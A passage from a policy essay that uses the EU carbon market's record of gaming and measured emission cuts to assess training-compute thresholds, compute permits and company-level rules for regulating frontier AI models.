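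The European Commission is better placed to check whether models cluster just under the limit, because developers of general-purpose models must record their training compute in their technical documentation and supply it on request. The Commission could compare the number of models on either side of 10^25 without publishing any company's figures, although most open-source models below the threshold are exempt from the documentation requirement.

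### Why training runs may cluster less than chips

The loss of ability that Heim and Koessler describe should discourage developers from clustering just under the threshold, but less so when the cut required is small. Reducing a training run from 1.05 × 10^25 operations to 0.99 × 10^25 is a cut of 6 per cent, which sets the developer back by about three weeks of progress at the eight-month halving rate. A developer planning to use 5 × 10^25 would have to give up 80 per cent of it, or about a year and a half of progress.

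Developers whose plans put them close to the threshold could stop just short of it, since they can end training after any number of tokens. They might not need to stop early, because generating less private synthetic data, or moving work into a category that the Commission doesn't count, would also lower the reported figure. The reported figures could then cluster just below the threshold even if the computation that developers actually used did not.

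The strength of the incentive probably matters most. A chipmaker could lose the whole Chinese market for a chip above the export limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter after the 2025 halt to H20 sales. The duties above a compute threshold are much lighter, especially for developers below the American revenue tests. A company expecting hundreds of millions in sales has little reason to weaken its model to avoid those duties. It would have a much stronger reason if crossing the threshold allowed a regulator to block the model's release, as the bills now before Congress propose.

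## Whether emissions fell despite the gaming

A rule can do some good even when companies game it by designing products or accounts around its limit, because they still have to meet that limit. But reported emissions may fall without real emissions falling, and real emissions may fall for reasons unrelated to the rule. New European cars, for example, improved about twice as much in the laboratory as on the road, and some of the improvement on the road would have come without any limit.

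The EU carbon market is the best place to look for a real effect on emissions, because it has run since 2005 and researchers have data on plants inside and outside it. According to Bogachev and Venmans, the power stations and factories it covers emitted 50 per cent less in 2024 than in 2005, down from about 2 billion tonnes a year to 1 billion. Emissions outside the market, mainly from transport, buildings and farming, fell by 17 per cent.

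Most of the reported fall was probably real. Plants usually calculate their CO2 from the fuel they burn, and outside auditors check the result. The audited figures agree closely with what the same plants report to national pollution registers. Both sets of figures probably come from the same fuel records, so the agreement is better evidence against careless accounting than against fraud. The main known exception is the CO2 from burning wood, which the market counts as zero.

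### Too many allowances, and the repair

Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, describe how governments lacked reliable emissions data when they gave out the first allowances, which encouraged companies to overstate their emissions. Governments also tended to be generous with allowances to protect their own industries. The price of an allowance climbed above €30, then halved in April 2006 when the first audited figures showed that plants had emitted less than the cap allowed. Companies could not carry these allowances over into 2008, so by the end of 2007 they were practically worthless.

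The EU set a tighter cap for 2008 to 2012, but the financial crisis then cut industrial output and left companies with allowances they didn't need. Companies also handed in more than a billion offset credits from abroad by the end of 2012, which freed an equal number of allowances to sell or save. The allowance price stayed below €10 from the start of 2012 to the start of 2018.

The EU repaired the market in stages. It postponed the sale of 900 million allowances, lowered the cap every year from 2013, and stopped accepting offset credits after 2020. In 2019 it started the Market Stability Reserve, which holds back allowances from auction when companies have too many and releases them when they have too few. At the start of 2023 the EU cancelled about 2.5 billion of the allowances in the reserve, more than the covered plants now emit in two years. The cap for 2030 is 62 per cent below 2005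 emissions.

### Comparing similar plants

It is hard to tell how much of the 50 per cent fall in emissions the market caused. Europe's economy was already shifting towards services, some factories closed in the financial crisis or lost business to Chinese competitors, and governments subsidised wind and solar farms separately. Covered emissions fell faster in Europe than in the same industries in the United States, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. But those countries had cheap shale gas, nuclear closures or carbon prices of their own, so comparing them with Europe doesn't isolate the market's effect.

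Researchers get closer to an answer by comparing regulated plants with similar unregulated ones, which the market's entry rules make possible. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, give the example of two firms that each have 30 megawatts of boiler capacity. One firm has a 25-megawatt plant and a 5-megawatt plant. The larger plant is above the 20-megawatt cut-off, so the firm has to buy or hold allowances. The other firm has two 15-megawatt plants and stays outside the market. Both firms face the same fuel prices and recessions.

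The calculation compares changes in emissions instead of levels. Suppose two plants each emitted 50,000 tonnes before the market began, and the regulated one now emits 36,000 tonnes and the unregulated one 40,000. The regulated plant has cut its emissions by 28 per cent, but they would probably have fallen to 40,000 tonnes without the market, as the other plant's did. The market's estimated effect is therefore a cut of 4,000 tonnes, or 10 per cent of what the regulated plant would have emitted.

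This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that emissions from the two groups of plants would have changed in the same way without the market. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether the two groups' emissions followed similar trends before 2005. The method also assumes that the market did not affect the unregulated plants. If those plants took customers from regulated rivals, their emissions would rise and the market would seem more effective than it was.

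### What the comparisons found

Colmer and colleagues matched 149 regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones, using fuel records from 1996 to 2012. Emissions in the two groups moved closely together until trading began. The market then cut the regulated firms' emissions by 14 per cent in its first phase and 16 per cent in its second. These cuts account for 28 to 47 per cent of the fall in French industrial emissions over those years.

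For these firms at least, the cut in emissions looks real rather than the result of leakage, where emissions move elsewhere. Output and employment did not fall, and the firms did not import more carbon-intensive materials or buy more electricity in place of fuel. They invested in cleaner equipment instead.

The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* summarises a study by Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans. Using 408 matched plants in France, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain, they estimated that the trading system cut emissions by 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012. With so few plants, the result is barely statistically significant. Bogachev and Venmans have since extended this work to 2023 with almost 2,000 plants in the same countries.

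| Period | Price of an allowance | Colmer and colleagues | OECD | Bogachev and Venmans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | Over €30, then almost nothing | 14% cut | 6% cut | Used as the starting point |
| 2008–2012 | About €30, then mostly €8 to €15 | 16% cut | 15% cut | 12% cut |
| 2013–2020 | Below €10 until 2018, then about €25 | – | – | 18% cut |
| 2021–2023 | Roughly €30 to €100 | – | – | 41% cut |

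The last figure is the most striking and the least certain. Its standard error implies a range of about 21 to 57 per cent, and the three years it covers include the surge in gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Bogachev and Venmans allow for shocks that hit a whole country, but regulated plants may have responded to expensive gas differently from smaller, unregulated ones. But governments also brought in more climate policies for unregulated plants after 2015. The comparison therefore probably understates the market's effect, because it measures the market against those policies rather than against no policy.

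Bogachev and Venmans apply the 41 per cent to the whole market and get a saving of roughly 800 million tonnes a year. That would mean emissions without the market would have stayed close to their 2005 level, and that wind subsidies, factory closures and everything else explain very little of the fall. This is hard to believe, because the matched plants are mostly small, whereas the largest part of the fall came from electricity, where subsidies for renewable power mattered a great deal. The larger plants in the sample did cut more than the small ones, so the true figure could still be high, but a comparison of mostly small plants can't establish that.

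Bayer and Aklin studied whole sectors instead of single plants. They estimated what each country's covered sectors would have emitted without the market, using economic output and emissions from sectors outside the market. From 2008 to 2016, the covered sectors emitted 11.5 per cent less than this estimate, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 16.9 per cent. In total, the market saved about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8 per cent of total EU emissions. As a check, they applied the same method to transport, which was outside the market, and found no fall. This approach includes power stations and covers the whole EU, but it would wrongly attribute to the market any decline in heavy industry that the model missed.

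### A dissenting study and a wider review

Ciaccio, Moscone and Tosetti (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Firm Performance in Europe*, reach a much less favourable conclusion from data on 7,346 plants between 2001 and 2017. Regulated plants overall cut their emissions by about 13.5 per cent, much as in the other studies. But plants that did not trade allowances with others in the data cut theirs by 26 to 29 per cent, while those that traded showed no significant cut. Ciaccio and colleagues conclude that trading cancelled the benefits of the cap.

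The results don't support so strong a conclusion. Whether a plant trades depends partly on its emissions, because expanding plants have to buy allowances and shrinking plants can sell them. Grouping plants by whether they traded therefore partly groups them by their emissions, the outcome being measured. A plant that buys allowances instead of cutting emissions also doesn't raise the cap, because nobody else can use the allowances it buys.

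The study may also have counted some regulated plants as unregulated because the researchers failed to match them with their allowance accounts. The European register it uses lists CO2 only for plants that emit more than 100,000 tonnes a year, and Bogachev and Venmans point out that almost all of those are in the carbon market. Yet nearly two-thirds of the plants in the study are classed as unregulated.

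In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and markets around the world. On average, introducing a carbon price cut emissions by 10.4 per cent. Correcting for the tendency to publish striking results more readily than dull ones lowered the average to 6.8 per cent. The figure for the EU market was 7.3 per cent. The team judged that 46 per cent of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but leaving those out barely changed the average.

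In an earlier, widely cited review, Green estimated the effect at only 0 to 2 per cent. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues object that the review had no formal method for combining results. It also drew on far fewer studies than theirs. Their own search ended in March 2022, so it misses most of the evidence from the years when European allowances were expensive.

The evidence indicates that the EU carbon market cut emissions by around 10 per cent in its first decade. The effect has very likely grown since, though nobody knows by how much. The first decade's cut was modest for a policy that covered almost half of the EU's CO2, but it came while companies were inflating their early figures, importing doubtful credits and producing unnecessary cement to keep their free allowances.

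### When gaming works like a looser standard

Reynaert and Sallee's theory of who gains and loses from gaming helps explain how a gamed rule can still work. Gaming is cheaper than real technology and keeps prices down, so it affects car buyers much as relaxing the standard would.

Understated fuel figures also harm buyers, because someone who expects a car to use 5 litres per 100 kilometres and gets 6 may have chosen the wrong car. Without an emissions rule, the false figure also lets the manufacturer charge more. Under a strict rule, gaming lowers the manufacturer's compliance costs, which pushes prices down instead. In simulations of the European car market, this price effect was about ten times as large as the harm from mistaken choices, so buyers gained overall even when they fully believed the false figures.

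That gain doesn't extend to the climate. Reynaert and Sallee value the difference between apparent and real emission cuts at $1.2 billion for each year's new cars from 2010 to 2014, assuming that a tonne of CO2 does $40 of damage. That is 30 million tonnes over the lifetimes of each year's cars. The damage grows if the false figures make cars look cheap to run and people buy more of them.

A regulator who knows about the gaming can compensate by tightening the limit for everyone, but this fails if the gap keeps growing or differs widely between manufacturers. Reynaert and Sallee also find that a standard roughly triples a firm's gain from gaming when its rivals are honest, so a small gap is unlikely to stay small.

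### Bad credits and bad reports

The harm from a false figure also depends on what the rule lets a company do with it. Under an emissions cap, a company that hands in a worthless credit is allowed to emit a tonne that the cap would otherwise have prohibited. A company that only publishes its emissions gets no extra right to emit by understating them. If it buys renewable energy certificates from an old hydroelectric dam and reports zero, it misleads customers and investors, but the false figure affects its emissions only if someone would have acted on the true one.

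Gaming is more dangerous under a cap, but a cap can also limit the effect of some kinds of gaming. When a cement works makes surplus clinker to keep its free allowances, the extra emissions use up allowances that other plants then can't use. If allowances are scarce, total emissions stay the same. In 2012 allowances were plentiful, so the extra CO2 added to total emissions, at least in the short term. A cap can't limit the effect of credits that add to the supply of allowances, or of emissions that are never counted.

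A billion worthless credits have the same effect as raising the cap by a billion tonnes. The EU could later undo much of this by cancelling allowances. Since warming depends on total emissions over time, cancelling an allowance in 2023 can make up for a bad credit from 2010, if a company would eventually have used that allowance. No similar remedy exists for misleading company reports, though these did less damage.

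### What the successful rules had in common

Four features of the EU market look important: most emissions are easy to measure near their source, a cap limits the total, companies pay heavy penalties for breaking the rules, and the EU can tighten those rules. The evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others.

Reliable measurement is the best-supported explanation for why emissions fell under some schemes despite the gaming. Plants can reliably calculate the CO2 from burning fuel, whereas the figures for forest credits, cookstoves and methane leaks all rested on much rougher estimates. Evaluators also depend on measurement to tell how far emissions fell. The review estimates that China's regional pilot markets cut emissions by 13.1 per cent, almost twice the European figure, with prices below $8 a tonne. That may reflect cheap opportunities to cut emissions, but where plants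 have a reason to understate their figures and auditors are weak, some of an apparent cut may not be real.

A carbon price can cut emissions without a cap. British Columbia's carbon tax, which sets no limit on total emissions, cut them by an estimated 5.4 per cent, and Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found no clear difference between taxes and markets across all the schemes. Even the loose European cap of 2005 to 2007 had some effect, probably because allowances for 2008 onwards still traded at €15 to €20 while those for 2007 were losing all their value, so a company planning a new boiler could expect to pay for its emissions. But without a cap, a government can't promise any particular total. A cap also still limits total emissions when gaming only shifts permits between plants, a protection that a tax lacks.

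The effect of penalties is harder to assess, because all the regulated plants in these studies faced the same ones. A company that handed in too few allowances paid €40 for each missing tonne in the first phase and has paid €100 or more since 2008, and it must still hand in the missing allowances. When allowances sold for less than €10, almost any company would rather buy them than pay the fine. At that price, companies had little reason to cut emissions and even less to cheat. Nobody has tested what the market would have achieved with weaker penalties.

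The estimated effect grew as the EU withdrew allowances and the price rose, which is consistent with the power to tighten the rules having made a difference. Bayer and Aklin argue that this power mattered even earlier, because companies that expected stricter rules had a reason to invest while allowances were still cheap, but they did not measure what companies believed. The number of free allowances also mattered. In the study summarised by the OECD, plants with more free allowances than they needed made no significant cut in emissions, although in theory they could have profited by cutting emissions and selling the surplus. The same study suggests that halving the free allowances would have raised the overall cut from 10 per cent to about 25 per cent.

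Tightening also depends on politics. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, with measured emissions and legal penalties, but a new government abolished it two years later. The few studies of its effect are too weak to show whether it achieved anything. Bogachev and Venmans consider this kind of reversal the greatest threat to the European market, particularly once a second market puts a carbon price on home heating and motor fuel.

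### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol lacked several of these features. It capped only rich countries' emissions, and Russia's cap was so loose that it required no cuts. The penalty for missing a target was having to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. Canada was heading far over its limit when it announced in 2011 that it would leave, and it faced no penalty. Countries also had to agree to any tightening of their own targets.

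The evidence on whether emissions fell is mixed. Aichele and Felbermayr found that Kyoto commitments cut countries' emissions at home but not their carbon footprints, which include imports. French manufacturers in the European carbon market, however, made real cuts without importing more carbon. These findings don't strictly conflict, because Aichele and Felbermayr's trade data cover whole economies and end while the European market was still in its trial phase.

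Kyoto's clearest success may have come through the European carbon market, which the EU set up partly to meet its Kyoto target. Bayer and Aklin estimate that the market cut emissions by 1.2 billion tonnes, almost half of what EU governments had promised under the treaty. A government could leave Kyoto without paying for the tonnes it owed, but a German steelworks could not leave the carbon market while it was still operating.

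## What the carbon record implies for crude AI thresholds

The European carbon market's 20-megawatt cut-off is a poor guide to a plant's emissions because it doesn't account for the plant's fuel or how many hours a year it runs. But officials use it only to decide who must measure their emissions and hand in allowances. The number of allowances a plant needs depends on that later, far more accurate measurement.

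### A first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as the same kind of first filter. They argue that the duties attached to a metric should match its quality. A crude metric such as training compute should trigger only light duties, mainly notification and testing, while burdensome or lasting duties should require better evidence, such as capability test results. They would allow a few precautions from the start, provided developers can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

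Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the ecological risk in depth only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Institute for Law and AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise describes a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and adds that the threshold needs a mechanism for updates.

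Critics of compute thresholds often propose testing for dangerous capabilities directly. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that without a filter, someone would have to test every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and fully testing each model costs $1 million. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. If a threshold selected 50 models for testing, including nine of the dangerous ones, the cost would fall to $50 million. The threshold would select 41 models that aren't dangerous and miss one that is, but it would still catch 90% of the dangerous models at 5% of the cost.

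That saving is worth having only if the tests are good and somebody acts on the results. The second step is the reliable one in the carbon market, but in AI it is a capability test that the developer usually designs and runs.

### Tradable compute permits

A more ambitious proposal would put a price on computation. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph suggested in February 2026 that a regulator cap the total computation available for high-stakes training runs and auction tradable permits to developers. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would make compliance cheaper than evasion.

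In an invented example, permits cost $1 million per 10^24 operations and two developers each plan a run of 2 × 10^26. The evaluators give the more careful developer a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs permits for 1.6 × 10^26 operations and pays $160 million. They give the other a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs permits for 3 × 10^26 operations and pays $300 million. The less careful developer could save up to $140 million by improving its safeguards or by persuading the evaluators that it had, so much of the gaming would probably shift from the compute count to the multiplier.

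Trading also suits carbon better than compute. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whoever emits it, so a regulator doesn't need to care who buys the allowance. But a single developer using 10^26 operations can produce one very capable model, while a hundred developers sharing them would produce a hundred much weaker ones. Permits would tend to go to whoever could pay most, probably the companies training the largest models. A cap on the total would therefore not limit how capable the most advanced model could be.

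Christoph argues that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". The evidence on carbon mostly supports this, since several schemes cut emissions despite the gaming. But those studies measured CO2, which causes the warming. An equally successful price on compute would reduce the number of operations, and nobody knows how much that would reduce the danger.

Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and treats permits as one layer alongside evaluations and incident reports. Developers might also split their runs to stay below the threshold for high-stakes training, and a government could use the monitoring system to spy on private companies. Christoph expects a compute market to need years of adjustment, as carbon markets did with their surplus allowances and doubtful offsets.

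*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similar market, but to cut AI's electricity use and emissions and to let universities and small companies earn money from efficient methods. The scheme covers the computation used to run models. Bornstein and Bedi also see a safety benefit, because they worry about a few companies controlling the most powerful systems. But the scheme could increase the risk of the disasters that AI laws target. Their example of what scarcity can achieve is DeepSeek, which developed more efficient methods when it could not buy the best chips. Such methods let more developers build a capable model below a compute threshold.

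### Hooker's and Ball's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that compute is good enough even for a first filter. She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and predicts that the thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Researchers have repeatedly failed to predict which abilities appear at which scale, so legislators can't know where to set the threshold. If it is too low, regulators have too many models to examine, and if it is too high, the rule has no practical effect.

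Hooker's evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute is narrower, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the 6 × N × D formula, training Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations and training Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. Llama still won with about a fifth of the compute, but it was also newer, so the comparison mainly shows how methods improve over time. Such improvement is a good reason to update a compute threshold, but a weaker reason to abandon it. As Transformer points out, the leading language models when Hooker wrote in 2024 were still generally those trained with the most compute.

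Hooker also notes that toxic text and leaks of personal data occur in models far below either threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is the wrong trigger for such harms and say most AI rules should not depend on it. Hooker led Cohere's research lab at the time, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had an interest in the outcome. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) draws on Hooker's essay and warns that developers may game the thresholds instead of reducing risk.

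The policy writer Dean Ball makes a different objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. American banking law sets stricter rules for banks with more capital, and banks have a reason to accept them because they generally want to grow. But compute is a cost that every developer wants to reduce. Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. A developer that got the same result with a tenth less computation would save about $7 million, with or without a threshold.

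Fuel costs money, so factories tried to save it long before anyone taxed carbon. A factory that burns less gas also emits less CO2, so saving money usually improves both the carbon metric and the climate. A developer also saves money by training the same model with fewer operations, but this lowers the compute count without making the model any less dangerous.

Even so, Ball would accept reporting duties for models that use frontier amounts of compute. A later post, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, says thresholds are fine for getting the main developers to talk to the government, but probably ineffective for any rule that imposes real costs. This position is close to Heim and Koessler's, and differs mostly on how much a regulator can build on the first filter.

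### When one missed model could do all the harm

Emissions add up, so a carbon rule that covers 80 per cent of a country's emissions can still prevent much of the damage. But a single model might be enough to cause an AI disaster, and on this view a filter that catches four dangerous models and misses a fifth achieves nothing.

The arithmetic is kinder to the filter than that. Suppose there are five dangerous models, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

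1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

If the filter finds four of the five models and regulators make those four completely safe, only the missed model's 2 per cent risk remains, so about four-fifths of the risk is gone. Small independent risks add up almost like tonnes of carbon, so partial coverage brings a roughly proportional benefit.

That result depends on the assumptions, and each row below changes one of them:

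| Assumption | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal, independent risks, with four models made safe | 9.6% | 2.0% | 79% |
| The missed model has a 6% risk and the others 1% each | 9.7% | 6.0% | 38% |
| One covered developer moves below the threshold | 9.6% | 4.0% | 59% |
| Scrutiny only halves the risk of the four covered models | 9.6% | 5.9% | 39% |
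| One group of attackers has a 2% chance of success and needs any one of the models | 2.0% | 2.0% | None |

The second row is a real possibility in biology and chemistry, where small specialised models can be dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool. Researchers reversed its aim to search for toxic molecules, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that the researchers predicted would be at least as deadly. Such a list is far from a weapon, because an attacker would still have to make the substance. But a threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover a tool like this. President Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered some specialised models. The three state laws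 have no equivalent threshold.

Carbon rules that exempt small plants rarely miss a major polluter, because a small plant usually emits little. But a small AI model can be more dangerous than a large one, so a threshold based on size can miss it.

The third row is the AI version of leakage. Users, like developers, can move. If safeguards on four models send every would-be attacker to the fifth, the fifth becomes more dangerous than before. The last row shows the extreme case. Assuming that the models' risks are independent is more reasonable for accidents, such as a developer losing control of its own model, though developers that use similar methods may make the same mistakes.

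The fourth row may be the most relevant to current laws, which mostly require disclosure and self-testing. Nobody has measured how much such duties reduce risk, and assuming they halve it could be too generous. If scrutiny cut each covered model's risk by only a tenth, the rule would remove less than 8 per cent of the total risk. The problems can also combine. If one developer moves below the threshold and scrutiny halves the risk of the three that remain covered, the rule removes about 29 per cent.

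The calculation therefore shows that a filter that misses some models can still be useful, but it doesn't show that any existing threshold removes most of the risk. Unless many attackers behave as in the last row, scrutinizing the covered models more closely may reduce risk as much as catching the missed one.

### What a badly placed line costs

A threshold that wrongly covers harmless models costs more when the duties it triggers are heavier. Suppose it covers 40 such models. If each developer only has to file a report that costs $200,000 to prepare, the mistake costs $8 million. If each model needs a licence that takes three months to get, and would have earned $100 million in that time, the mistake costs up to $4 billion.

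*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument for registration duties, where a misplaced threshold at worst makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Rules that block a model's release need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt. Unnecessary paperwork is still a burden, however. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax", and regulators who receive hundreds of reports on harmless models have less time for the few that matter.

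Heim and Koessler recommend a higher threshold for stricter requirements. Stricter requirements also give developers more reason to stay just below the threshold. A 2024 American bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required developers of smaller models to register and run benchmarks, and developers of larger ones to obtain a permit before training or release.

A cap depends on two figures that can be wrong, the threshold for covering a training run and the total computation allowed. If the total is too low, developers abandon useful and harmless training or pay heavily for permits. If it is too high, permits become almost worthless, as European carbon allowances did in 2007. A stricter cap would forbid any training run above a certain size, with exceptions for international safety research or for models with strong evidence of safety. It would restrict everyone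 training above that size, including developers whose models were harmless.

The bills now before Congress cover part of this range. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) prefers the transparency duties in the three state laws as a starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Crude thresholds suit those duties. A licensing law could use a crude threshold to decide who must apply, but it would need something better to decide who gets approval.

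### Combining several metrics

Legislators can't foresee every way around a threshold, so some repairs are meant to make the whole rule harder to escape. One is to use several metrics, but its effect depends on whether a model has to meet all of them or only one to be covered.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At the 2029 price, $100 million would buy about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would have effectively tripled the compute threshold without any vote. A rule that applies only to products that meet both of two tests is also easier to escape, as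 Nvidia showed with the A800 and H800 chips.

If meeting any one of the tests brings a model under a rule, a developer has to stay below all of them to avoid it. Transformer describes versions of SB 1047 that would have covered a model because of its compute, its cost or abilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. It admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". Such a rule would also cover more harmless models, so it suits a reporting duty better than a licensing requirement. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users, to catch models that many people rely on, although nobody can count users before release.

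Hooker would replace the single figure with a risk index made up of several measures. A threshold based on the index would depend less on any one measure, but someone would have to choose the weights, and a developer near the threshold could lower whichever component was easiest to change.

Carbon rules provide little evidence about combined triggers. Companies report two figures for their electricity emissions, but neither determines whether a rule applies to them.

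### Letting regulators designate models

The European Commission can already designate a dangerous model that falls below its threshold. American legislators have been more reluctant to give regulators such discretion. To meet opponents' concerns, California's legislature removed from SB 53 the Attorney General's power to adjust one of the law's definitions (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). In comments on an earlier California policy report, LawAI recommended naming a body to update definitions and giving it the information and expertise to do so.

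A regulator cannot designate a model it does not know about. If duties depend on developers finding dangerous abilities in their own models, developers have a reason not to look. A light registration duty at a lower compute threshold, combined with the regulator's own tests, would reduce both problems.

The nearest carbon counterpart to designating AI models individually is the Clean Development Mechanism's board, which approved projects one at a time and still issued far too many credits. Its task was harder in one way, because it had to judge what a factory would have done without money from the credits, whereas an AI regulator can test the model itself. The board's record is therefore a warning about case-by-case decisions, but not strong evidence against designation.

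### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing coverage on the company instead of the model. Its sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

This would cover some dangers that a count of one model's operations misses. A thief might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a company might run dozens of small models together as one powerful system. Regulators would also no longer have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A covered company could report regularly on the abilities and risks of all its models, and again before any decision likely to increase those abilities or risks substantially.

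Research spending is also a cost, so Ball's own objection to compute thresholds applies to this trigger. A company that spends $5 billion a year would have to stop developing frontier models to get below $1 billion, but one that spends $1.05 billion might get there by buying services from a supplier or reclassifying some staff. Companies want to increase revenue, which California uses as a trigger for its heavier duties, but a revenue threshold misses well-funded laboratories with few sales.

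Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a larger gap. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, small companies could build such models without meeting any spending test. They say they have no "very good answer" to this, and mainly suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient. They also discuss a mixed design, in which one large model brings the whole company under the law. California's law partly works this way.

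The carbon record offers some support for rules that cover the whole company. A rule that counted all of a company's plants would have caught the pollution that some firms shifted out of California, though the state may lack the power to impose such a rule. Europe's emissions limits for new cars already apply to each manufacturer's average, so a company can't escape them by moving sales between its own models. But manufacturers could still game the test used to calculate the average.

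### Anti-avoidance clauses and independent measurement

A developer could try to avoid a company-level rule by splitting itself up. If it spends $1.8 billion, for example, it could create two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that other areas of law have dealt with this for decades. Bank regulators look at common control, labour law can treat linked firms as one employer, and courts can hold owners responsible for a sham company. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this kind of evasion to be obvious because few companies are at the frontier.

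California's ban on resource shuffling is a discouraging precedent from carbon regulation, because regulators can hardly tell why an electricity supplier swapped customers. A clause that required proof that a developer chose distillation or heavy inference to avoid a threshold would probably have the same problem, because both methods have good commercial uses. Common-ownership rules are easier to apply, since a regulator can check who controls two subsidiaries without proving why the company created them. The November 2026 chip rule is similarly concrete when it adds together data centres that work as one.

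Independent measurement is the safeguard that has been best tested in carbon accounting, through aircraft surveys of methane and fuel meters in cars. Both let researchers find errors without first knowing the cause. But finding an error doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it, as America's unanswered satellite alerts about methane leaks show.

For AI, independent measurement would mean outside tests of models and access to the records behind a compute count. SB 53 once required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement too. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, under commitments that remain voluntary. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations called for mandatory, independent audits (ARI,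 2026). The record of carbon credits suggests that the regulator, not the developer, should also choose the auditor.
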